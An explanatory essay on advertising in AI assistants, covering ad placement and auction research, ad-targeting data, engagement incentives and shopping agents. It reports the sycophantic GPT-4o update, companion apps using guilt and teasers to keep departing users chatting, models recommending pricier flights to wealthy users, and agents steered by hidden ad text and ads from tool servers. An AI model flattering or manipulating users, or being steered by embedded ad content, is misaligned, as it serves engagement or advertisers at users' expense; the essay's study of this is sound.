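*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how an ad's position in an assistant's answer affects people's reactions. It used 258 conversations and created four versions of each answer, with the same ad placed before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions in pairs, once with the ad marked as sponsored and once without the mark. They made 18,576 judgments on six measures, including which version read more naturally, which ad was easier to notice, which ad they would be more likely to click and which version they preferred overall.

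The researchers turned the comparisons into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so each position would score 0.25 if people liked them all equally.

| | Before the answer | Late in the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, ad labelled | 0.176 | 0.252 | 0.364 |
| Overall preference, ad unlabelled | 0.132 | 0.352 | 0.281 |

Readers preferred labelled ads to come after the answer, which is where ChatGPT puts them. Without a label, they preferred the ad late in the text, where it interrupted less. This preference was modest. Based on the ratio of the two positions' scores, about 125 people preferred the late position for every 100 who preferred the end, leaving ties aside.

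Labelled ads placed after the answer also ranked first for clicks, so OpenAI can please readers and advertisers with the same choice. Even when ads were unlabelled, people thought they would be more likely to click one after the answer (0.325) than one late in the text (0.199), so a company paid by the click seems to have little reason to move its ads into the text. A company paid for sales might find ads inside answers more attractive, because a reader who trusts the advice can buy the product it names without clicking. This might be especially so when advertisers complain, as some of ChatGPT's do, that clicks lead to few purchases.

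Every version in the study contained an ad, so the study can't show how much people would mind an ad compared with none. Companies also can't easily replace the human judges with AI models, because eight leading models changed their verdict in 31% of cases, on average, when the researchers changed only the order of the two answers.

### How an auction could choose the words

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and picking one, partly at random. *Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting advertisers bid to change those probabilities, with a penalty that keeps the answer close to what the model would have written without the bids.

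The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If π₀(a) is the probability of token a without ads and π(a) is its probability with them, the divergence is

D = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

where the sum covers every possible token. It is zero if advertising changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The auction tries to maximise

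expected value to advertisers − β × expected total of D over the whole answer

The number β sets how heavily distortion is penalized, so advertisers can change the text a lot when β is low but hardly at all when it is high.

Writing an answer then goes like this:

1. For each possible next token, every advertiser reports how much the rest of the answer would be worth to it. In practice the platform would estimate these values with a model of its own, because advertisers could not respond fast enough.
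2. The platform works out a separate version of the probabilities for each advertiser. It multiplies π₀(a) by e raised to the power of the reported value divided by β, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. It picks an advertiser at random, according to weights that reflect how much each stands to gain, and draws the next token from that advertiser's version.
4. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule. An advertiser gains weight if its version made the chosen token more likely than the others' versions did.
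5. When the answer is complete, the final weights determine each advertiser's chance of winning the ad. Payments are set so that no advertiser can expect to gain by misreporting its values.

Suppose an answer about standing desks is about to name one of three invented brands, Alder, Birch or Cedar. Being named is worth 1.39 cents to Birch and 1.95 cents to Cedar, Alder does not advertise, and β is 1 cent. Step 2 multiplies Birch's probability by 4 in Birch's version of the probabilities (e to the power of 1.39 is about 4) and Cedar's by 7 in Cedar's version, then rescales each version. With these numbers, the two advertisers start with equal weights, so the overall chances are the average of the two versions.

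| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ads | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Birch's version | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| Cedar's version | 44% | 12.5% | 44% |
| What the reader gets | 44% | 31% | 25% |

If the model writes "Birch", Birch's weight rises from 50% to 80%, because its version was four times as likely to produce the word. The divergence between the first row and the last is 0.16, so the penalty is 0.16 cents. The advertisers' expected gain is larger, at about 0.77 cents, so the result counts as an improvement in the auction. If β were 10 cents, Alder's share would fall only from 70% to 68%.

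Liu and colleagues report that in simulations their auction raised more revenue than the alternatives they tried and kept answer quality high. But the KL penalty measures changes in wording, which are a poor guide to harm. In the example, 26 of every 100 readers get a different recommendation, for a penalty of less than a fifth of a cent each, and the penalty would be the same whether Birch's desks were excellent or badly made.

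A stricter rule would admit an ad only if it raised total welfare, meaning the gains to everyone involved minus the losses. If an ad leads a traveller to pay $1,300 for a flight no better than the $600 one they would have bought, the traveller loses $700 and the airlines together gain $700. Total welfare does not rise, so the rule would reject the ad. It would allow an ad for a desk that suits the user better than any they knew about. It could also allow an ad that slightly annoys the user but is worth a lot to the seller, so it does not fully protect users. The rule's main drawback is that the platform would have to know how each recommendation affects the user, whereas it can calculate a KL penalty from the model's own probabilities.

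### Who sees ChatGPT's ads, and on what subjects

Research on ChatGPT in actual use has mostly examined the ads rather than the answers. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa released the largest academic study in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations, or fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. Three of the four researchers discussed who sees the ads in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an October 2026 article for the Brookings Institution.

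Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. The odds of receiving one fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income. At that rate, an account from a neighbourhood where the median income was $50,000 higher would have between a quarter and a half of the odds, depending on how the 2% was rounded. This may seem surprising, since advertisers usually pay more to reach wealthier people. The study could not establish the cause. It found no significant relationship with race, but its sample was too small to rule one out.

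Retailers and companies in the information sector placed about 57% of the ads. The ads generally promoted a company rather than a single product, and the researchers found them clearly separated from the answers.

Marketing firms have also published figures on how often ads appear by subject. In August, *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* (Rijo, 2026) reported Adthena data showing ads on 4.47% of American queries. By its figures, ads appeared on roughly 7.3% of retail queries and 3.6% of other queries. A month later, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats* (Southern, 2026) covered data on American desktop users. The 47% rate is not comparable with Adthena's rates because a chat can include many queries, each of which could show an ad.

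SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found ads on 29% of healthcare prompts, compared with 3% in Google's AI Mode. About one ad in seven was unrelated to the prompt, and the share was more than half for relationships and for news and politics. These mismatches are weak evidence that OpenAI isn't shaping conversations to suit its advertisers, since the ads would probably fit better if it were.

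SE Ranking also checked whether ChatGPT's answers cited advertisers as sources. In 96.4% of cases they did not, so it is unlikely that advertising in ChatGPT routinely gets a company cited. A smaller effect is still possible, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they had not advertised. An answer can also recommend a company without citing its website. In AI Mode, advertisers appeared among the sources 11.5% of the time, according to MediaPost, or about three times as often as in ChatGPT.

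### How separate answers could still drift

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the answers as independent and unbiased, and the systems that choose the ads are separate from those that write the answers. But OpenAI runs both, and it regularly decides which new version of the answering model to release.

Suppose OpenAI has two candidate models that users rate equally highly. One ends slightly more of its answers by offering to compare products, so that 26% of queries concern shopping instead of 24%. At Adthena's rates, this would increase the number of ads by about 1.6%. If revenue rose in proportion, the increase would be worth $33 million a year at the pre-holiday run rate of $2 billion. If managers consider revenue when choosing, they will tend to pick this model. After twenty such choices, ChatGPT could bring up shopping much more often than it does now, even though no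 advertiser had paid to influence its answers and nobody had instructed it to sell anything.

The same could happen without anyone looking at revenue, if a company favoured versions of its assistant that lead to longer conversations, which also have room for more ads. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted its answers, because they have no access to its training data or methods.

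An ad could also influence an assistant's answer even if the assistant's maker didn't sell the ad. Assistants increasingly use tools that other companies run, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tool servers that pass ads to the assistants that call them.

### What would detect it

Comparing answers from before and after ads arrived cannot show on its own whether ads changed them. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* calls it a "smoking gun" that the firm's clients' visibility in ChatGPT began to change in December 2025. But OpenAI changes its models often and for many reasons, so some change is likely in any six-week period.

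A better test of whether advertisers get favourable treatment would follow two groups of similar products, only one of which starts to advertise. Suppose ChatGPT recommends the advertised desks in 10% of relevant answers before the campaign and 14% afterwards, while the other desks go from 10% to 13%. Three of the four percentage points then probably have another cause, such as a new model that names more brands, and only one might be due to the ads. Even that one could be due to the product's quality, because companies often advertise just after launching something good. An advertiser with many products could solve this problem by choosing at random which ones to promote.

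The tester would also have to keep the simulated users the same across groups. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University in which Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average to wealthy profiles than to poor ones. If the accounts in one group looked richer, a tester could easily mistake the price difference for an advertiser's influence. Simulated accounts also have limits, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) warns that outside auditors struggle to build representative samples.

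A gradual drift towards shopping needs a different test, because it would affect every product and perhaps every user. Someone could ask ChatGPT the same few thousand neutral questions each month, on subjects such as sore backs or bored children, and count the answers that mention something to buy. They could put the same questions to an assistant without ads and see whether the gap between the two counts widens, particularly on subjects where ads are common. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 24% to 26%, at the usual standard of significance, would require about 7,300 independent answers from each version of ChatGPT. The August study involved many more conversations than that, so the cost should not be prohibitive.

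Such a test could show that ChatGPT had become more commercial but not why, since OpenAI might have added shopping advice because people find it useful. OpenAI could settle the question by having a team with no access to advertising data choose a version of the model, then comparing that version's answers with those of the one it released. It could also publish the measures it uses to decide which version to release, so that outsiders could check whether they include advertising revenue or time spent in the app.

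## Whether the model rewards holding people's attention

Social networks earn more when people scroll for longer, and Anthropic expects ads to give the makers of AI assistants a similar incentive. The strength of that incentive depends on what advertisers pay for and what an extra hour of conversation costs to provide. ChatGPT's best-documented failure of this kind came more than nine months before it carried ads.

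### What an extra hour brings in

Advertising revenue is the product of four numbers:

revenue = users × use per user × ad load × price per ad

If use is measured in hours, ad load is the number of ads per hour. When people use the assistant for 10% longer and the other three numbers stay the same, revenue rises by 10%. In practice, those numbers may fall. For example, someone who spends an extra hour discussing a film may see few ads, or ads that advertisers would pay little to show.

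*State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of research by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, puts ChatGPT use at about 215 minutes per user per month, or 43 hours a year. If ads bring in $1.70 per user per year, they earn about 4 cents per hour of use.

An extra hour of free use could easily cost OpenAI more than it earns. At OpenAI's prices for developers, a typical answer costs 0.7 cents, so an hour with 20 answers costs 14 cents. Even in the United States, where Adthena found ads on 4.47% of queries, ads worth 4 cents each would bring in only 0.18 cents per query, or about 3.6 cents for the hour. OpenAI's real costs are presumably below its prices, so outsiders can't tell whether it currently gains or loses money on that hour.

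An assistant's maker gains from longer use only once the ads beside an average answer earn more than the answer costs. OpenAI may be close to that point. In this example, ads would just cover the cost of an answer if OpenAI's American ad load doubled and that cost halved.

### Views, clicks and sales

Suppose Ana spends five minutes asking ChatGPT which mattress to buy and sees one ad. Ben spends three hours talking about a breakup and sees three. Ana has a 10% chance of clicking her ad and a 2% chance of buying the product. For each of Ben's ads, the chances are one in 1,000 and one in 20,000. With these invented numbers, OpenAI could expect to earn:

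| What advertisers pay for | From Ana, in 5 minutes | From Ben, in 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A view, at 4 cents | 4 cents | 12 cents |
| A click, at $4 | 40 cents | 1.2 cents |
| A sale, at $40 | 80 cents | 0.6 cents |

Ben earns OpenAI more than Ana does only when advertisers pay for views. Most ChatGPT campaigns now use click-based or outcome-based bidding, so OpenAI would gain far more from steering Ben's conversation towards mattresses than from keeping him talking for another hour. This gives OpenAI an incentive to steer people towards shopping, which could be harder to notice than an attempt to keep them online.

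How much people use ChatGPT still matters when advertisers pay for clicks. OpenAI can't know when Ana will next need something, so it wants her to be in the habit of asking ChatGPT first. This gives OpenAI more reason to encourage frequent visits than long ones.

### Why a subscription can also reward dependence

Heavy use by a subscriber on a flat fee costs the company money, but people who rarely use a product tend to cancel it.

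Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $5 a month to serve, and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for 20 months, and the company keeps $300 after the cost of serving them. Now suppose people grow so attached to the assistant that they use it twice as much and only 3% cancel each month. The average stay rises to about 33 months and the company keeps about $333, even though serving each subscriber now costs $10 a month. Heavy users may also reach their plan's limits and buy a more expensive plan.

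The company would earn the same $333 whether people stayed because the assistant helped them or because they found it hard to give up. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes only the first possibility, that people will subscribe long term if ChatGPT really helps them. OpenAI says in the post that it does not aim to hold people's attention, but that it does track whether they return each day, week or month.

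### When ads pay because they mislead

Advertising could also harm users without keeping them online for longer. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, model a platform that mixes entertainment with ads for one firm's product. The product suits some people and not others, and the ad gives each viewer a good or bad impression of it. Sophisticated users know how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good, while naive users underestimate how often this happens.

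In one of the paper's examples, the product suits half of all users. The ad makes a good impression on 70% of those people and on 30% of the rest. Sophisticated users therefore put the chance that the product suits them at 70% after a good impression and 30% after a bad one. The average is still 50%, so the ad helps them choose without raising their total purchases. Naive users think an unsuitable product never makes a good impression. They are therefore certain that the product suits them after a good impression, and they put the chance at 23% after a bad one. Their average is 62%, so they buy too much, and the firm will pay the platform for that extra demand.

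If naive users misjudge the ads badly enough, the platform earns more from advertising than from a subscription, and it shows as many ads as they will tolerate. The firm selling the advertised product also raises its price, which hurts sophisticated users even if they never visit the platform. The main result is that both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. They are still worse off when the platform also sells an ad-free plan, and competition between platforms only partly helps. A tax on digital ad revenue can make consumers better off.

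The claim that only naive users' mistakes bring in extra money depends on a simplifying assumption about demand. Acemoglu and colleagues also say the model suits search less well, since people who search mainly want an answer, and many people use ChatGPT the same way. Above all, the model fixes how long people spend on the platform, so it can't show whether ads reward holding their attention. Acemoglu argues that they do in a separate essay with Simon Johnson for the Network Law Review. They expect generative AI to give companies many new ways to create outrage and "strong engagement", and doubt that more competition would help if the competitors also relied on ads.

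### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a more worrying case, in which ChatGPT praised the hunger of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

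OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. The signals cover accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

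A small change in weights can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose an honest reply about the cafe scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

User approval had been part of GPT-4o's training before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to choose between two answers millions of times a day and trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were hardly better at science or reasoning, but people loved them. One person who worked on the model called the resulting rise in daily users a "wow" bump.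 Some staff had warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI had a chance to stop the April update. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose among several candidate versions. OpenAI A/B tested them by giving them to small groups of users and comparing the results. According to four employees, users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going.

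OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer felt when the user read it, which may be long before they find out whether the advice was any good. But HH also did better on the daily return rate, which covers a longer period. The rollback did not solve the whole problem, because the version OpenAI restored was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman thought had been too sycophantic.

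### Usage targets

OpenAI came to judge its models by how much people used them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, helped bring in an audience measurement company in early 2023, and that some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned was an important measure of success.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

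Two months later Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the *Journal*, he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

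Altman's memo also delayed work on advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI was willing to postpone a new source of income to make its assistant more popular, so it clearly also wanted growth for reasons other than advertising income. It still missed its target of 1 billion weekly users, and was only nearing that number seven months later, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

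None of this proves that OpenAI set out to make people dependent. A company with a useful product would also want people to come back to it, and OpenAI says it reads return visits as a sign of usefulness. But return visits alone don't show that a product is useful, since people also return to slot machines, and the April tests had shown that flattery could increase return visits.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

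De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, then say goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Some replies used guilt ("You're leaving already?"), some hinted at a secret, and some role-played grabbing the user by the arm.

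| App | Manipulative replies | Ads at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average rate was 37.4% for the five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The two apps with the highest rates carried ads, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. All five also sold premium features. Six apps are too few to isolate the effect of advertising, but Replika and Character.ai behaved this way without ads.

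The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After saying goodbye, people who got a polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got a plea that the companion existed only for them stayed for 42 seconds.

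Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed. Guilt did not, even when the messages appealed to it, and enjoyment played no significant part. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, these tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. A company that depends on subscriptions could therefore lose money by using them. A company that sells ads by the view earns money immediately from the extra time users spend, though it also loses future revenue if they never return.

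ChatGPT has had a milder version of the most effective tactic. In March 2026, users complained that it was ending answers with teasers such as "you'll never believe", and some said they had stopped using it. OpenAI released an update to reduce these endings, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*. ChatGPT already carried ads by then, so the ads did not stop OpenAI from reducing teasers that might have lengthened conversations. But if the teasers were driving users away, a company that wanted people to keep coming back would also have had reason to reduce them.

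### Heavy use and dependence

It is harder to establish whether heavy use of an assistant harms people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and that using its voice mode made no difference. Participants largely decided how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

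OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people, showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Neither estimate measures how many of them would have had the same problems without ChatGPT. The *Times* also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

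Outside experts judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o in such conversations. The MIT laboratory agreed that GPT-5 was much better but found that it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. If heavy use does cause harm, a company that sells ads by the view would earn the most from the people most at risk.

### What ads add

ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, so income from ads cannot have caused the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI might already have been thinking about future ads, but neither newspaper investigation gives this as a reason for the update. OpenAI had other reasons to want people to use ChatGPT more. A growing audience attracts investors, some free users become subscribers, and Google was catching up.

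Advertising makes the biggest difference to what OpenAI earns from people who will never subscribe. Without ads, their extra questions only added to its costs, so OpenAI had good reason to limit free messages. Ads recover some of that cost and could eventually make those questions profitable. OpenAI already gives free users more messages if they accept ads.

OpenAI could also see a new model's effect on ad revenue within days, but might have to wait months to learn whether the model reduces cancellations. Managers with a target to meet would find it easier to act on the ad figures, just as they trusted the A/B tests over their own experts' doubts in April 2025.

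### Looking for a change after February 2026

I found no published comparison of ChatGPT's behaviour or session length before and after ads arrived. Huang gives no earlier figure to compare with ChatGPT's 215 minutes a month. Monthly use of Gemini rose by 14 minutes to 100, and that of Claude rose by 40 minutes to 120. Neither app had ads, so a rise in ChatGPT's figure would not by itself be evidence that ads caused it.

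Too much else changed at the same time for a simple comparison to work. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on February 13, four days after it began testing ads, though Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still used that model daily. On March 3, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). Later that month, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose to about 200% above their average. The people who left may have used ChatGPT more or less than those who stayed.

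Ads reached different countries at different times, so researchers could compare changes in use between similar countries with and without ads. But if OpenAI made the model more engaging everywhere, use would rise in both groups and the comparison would not show the effect.

Someone could catch a change like that by repeating the goodbye test on ChatGPT every month. If ChatGPT never tried to delay the user in 200 goodbyes, the true rate of such attempts would probably be below 1.5%. A rise in later months would show that the assistant had changed, but not why.

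Lawsuits may produce better evidence of motive. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of recklessly pursuing profit. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack. The allegations are unproven, but if the courts order OpenAI to hand over internal records, the records could show whether its managers considered ad revenue or time spent when they chose which version of ChatGPT to release.

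## Whether advertising would survive in the economy the companies predict

OpenAI has told investors that it expects to become one of the world's largest sellers of advertising by 2030. Some AI leaders expect agents to be able to do most office work within the same few years. Such agents could undermine advertising by doing people's shopping or taking their jobs.

### OpenAI's forecast for 2030

In April 2026 Axios reported the advertising revenue that OpenAI was forecasting in its presentations to investors.

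| Year | Forecast ad revenue | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 times |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 times |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 times |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 times |

The forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users in 2030, so each would bring in about $36 a year, 21 times the present $1.70. The number of users would grow only 2.3 times, so OpenAI is counting mainly on earning more from each one.

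Established ad sellers already earn more than $36 per user. Meta reported ad revenue of about $196 billion for 2025 and roughly 3.6 billion daily users across its apps, or about $55 for each. The figure per weekly user would be somewhat lower, because some people don't open the apps every day. Google made about $295 billion from ads that year but publishes no comparable user count. Even if it reached all of the roughly 5 billion internet users outside China, it would have earned about $59 from each.

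OpenAI would have to catch up quickly, and many of its new users will probably live in countries where ads earn little. Meta earned about $68 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada but less than $6 in Asia-Pacific in the last quarter of 2023, the most recent for which it gave a regional breakdown. OpenAI is also behind schedule, since it will probably earn less than $1 billion from ads in 2026. To earn $11 billion in 2027 by growing steadily from a run rate of $2 billion, it would have to reach a run rate of about $20 billion by the end of that year.

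The advertising market is big enough for OpenAI. WPP Media, which buys advertising for large companies, estimated in December 2025 that the world spent $1.14 trillion on ads that year. If spending grows by 6% a year, it will reach about $1.5 trillion in 2030, and OpenAI would need 7% of it, compared with the roughly 17% of the market that Meta already has.

### Advertising compared with wages

Workers worldwide earn far more than advertisers spend. The International Labour Organization estimated that workers, including the self-employed, received 52.4% of world income in 2024. The International Monetary Fund put world output at about $117 trillion in 2025, and the same share of that is roughly $61 trillion, more than fifty times the advertising market.

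Hank Green thought OpenAI's plan was to do the work of 40% of people at a fraction of the cost. If OpenAI charged a tenth of what those workers now earn, it would bring in about $2.4 trillion a year, or 24 times the 2030 advertising forecast.

OpenAI forecasts something much smaller. The Daily Upside's *As costs mount OpenAI touts early advertising win* cites a Bloomberg report from February 2026 that the company expected total revenue of $280 billion in 2030. If this forecast and the advertising forecast belong to the same plan, ads would provide 36% of the total and everything else would provide $180 billion, about what AI would earn by doing 3% of the world's paid work for a tenth of the wages. The total would also be smaller than the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $400 billion.

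OpenAI's leaders may still expect AI to do more than 3% of the world's work. Rivals would win some of the business, and competition could push the price of AI labour far below a tenth of a wage. Executives may also leave their boldest expectations out of a financial forecast because investors wouldn't believe them. But a company that expected to collect even a modest share of the world's wages by 2030 would have little reason to count on ads for a third of its revenue.

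### How shopping agents respond to ads

Most advertising depends on a person noticing it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested what happens when an AI agent looks at the products instead. They built a mock online shop and asked three models to pick something that would suit a typical person. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the products, varied their prices and ratings, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the product's quality.

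They then fitted a model that gives each product a score U and predicts the chance that the agent picks product j:

P(j) = e^Uⱼ / Σ e^Uₖ

The sum covers all eight products. Each label or position changes the score by a fixed amount. For GPT-4.1, a sponsored label lowers the score by 0.248, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by 0.78. A product with a 10% chance of being picked would therefore have an 8% chance with the label.

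The table starts with a bottom-row product that each agent would pick 10% of the time. The second line combines the published estimates for the label and the row.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Sponsored label and a move to the top row | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

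The sponsored label made all three agents slightly less likely to choose a product. But advertisers usually pay for a better position too, and with two of the three agents, a place in the top row helped a product far more than the label hurt it. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When the researchers also told them to put price first, the "Overall Pick" label lost much of its influence, so shoppers who say what they want may get some protection.

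Sellers could also influence the agents without paying the shop. The researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by almost 24 points. An assistant's maker would earn nothing from these rewrites unless it sold the rewriting service.

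The exact numbers won't apply to today's agents. During the study, an update to Gemini changed its preference from the bottom row to the top. The mock shop also had no detailed product pages, which a careful agent would read before buying. But the experiment shows that an agent can discount an ad's label and still be swayed by the placement the advertiser bought.

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) found that agents browsing the web engaged with ads when this helped with their task. When researchers added hidden text and descriptions that software could read to ads the agents had ignored, the agents began clicking on them reliably. An agent looking for a cheap hotel has no reason to reject a good offer just because the hotel paid to display it.

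### Ads written for agents

Agents also get information from tools that other companies run, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A shopping tool might put a paid listing for a desk at the top of its results, and what the user is told then depends on the agent's model.

In November 2026 *Ads for Agents* measured how common such ads were. The researchers contacted 332,130 server addresses, and 101,363 responded with a list of what they offered. Only 579 of those (0.57%) showed any evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads when sent test queries. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not inspect servers that require a login.

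The researchers also found 173 ad networks that sell space in AI products, but they found mentions of these networks on only ten of the servers. The operators of about half of the 226 servers had inserted ads themselves, mostly links that earn a commission. Adding words such as "buy" to a query changed many of the ads, so some servers were already adapting ads to what the user seemed to want.

Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, including the advertiser's name and the reason for choosing the ad. About 65% of the links hid where they led. Even if a server labels an ad, the agent may leave the label out of its answer.

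If agents generally react to labels as they did in the mock shop, an operator that labels its ads honestly will make fewer sales than one that doesn't. Agents' bias against labelled ads would then protect users only from advertisers that disclose their ads.

This market is still too small to replace the advertising that people see. But its early form suggests that when agents do the searching, sellers will pay the companies that supply agents with information. OpenAI would get that money only if it also controlled the supply of that information.

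### Sponsored Agents and the retreat from checkout

OpenAI's own experiment with agents in advertising still relies on a person's attention. *Reimagining advertising with AI* (OpenAI, September 16, 2026) announced a test of Sponsored Agents. Someone who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. They can ask it about a product's specifications or uses and then go to the advertiser's website (최, 2026, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*). OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. The test involves some advertisers in the United States.

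This makes the ad more like a salesperson. A desk company could answer ten questions from someone who would have left its website after a few seconds. Before ads came to ChatGPT, Digiday predicted that brands might compete to have their agents answer users' questions. If the user also sent an agent, the two agents could negotiate without a person watching, but OpenAI's test doesn't include this.

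OpenAI has had less success earning fees on purchases. Its Instant Checkout let people confirm shipping details and pay a merchant inside ChatGPT. The merchant handled delivery, returns and customer support, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). In March 2026, six months after the launch, OpenAI moved payment from ChatGPT to retailers' apps and websites, as Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026) reports.

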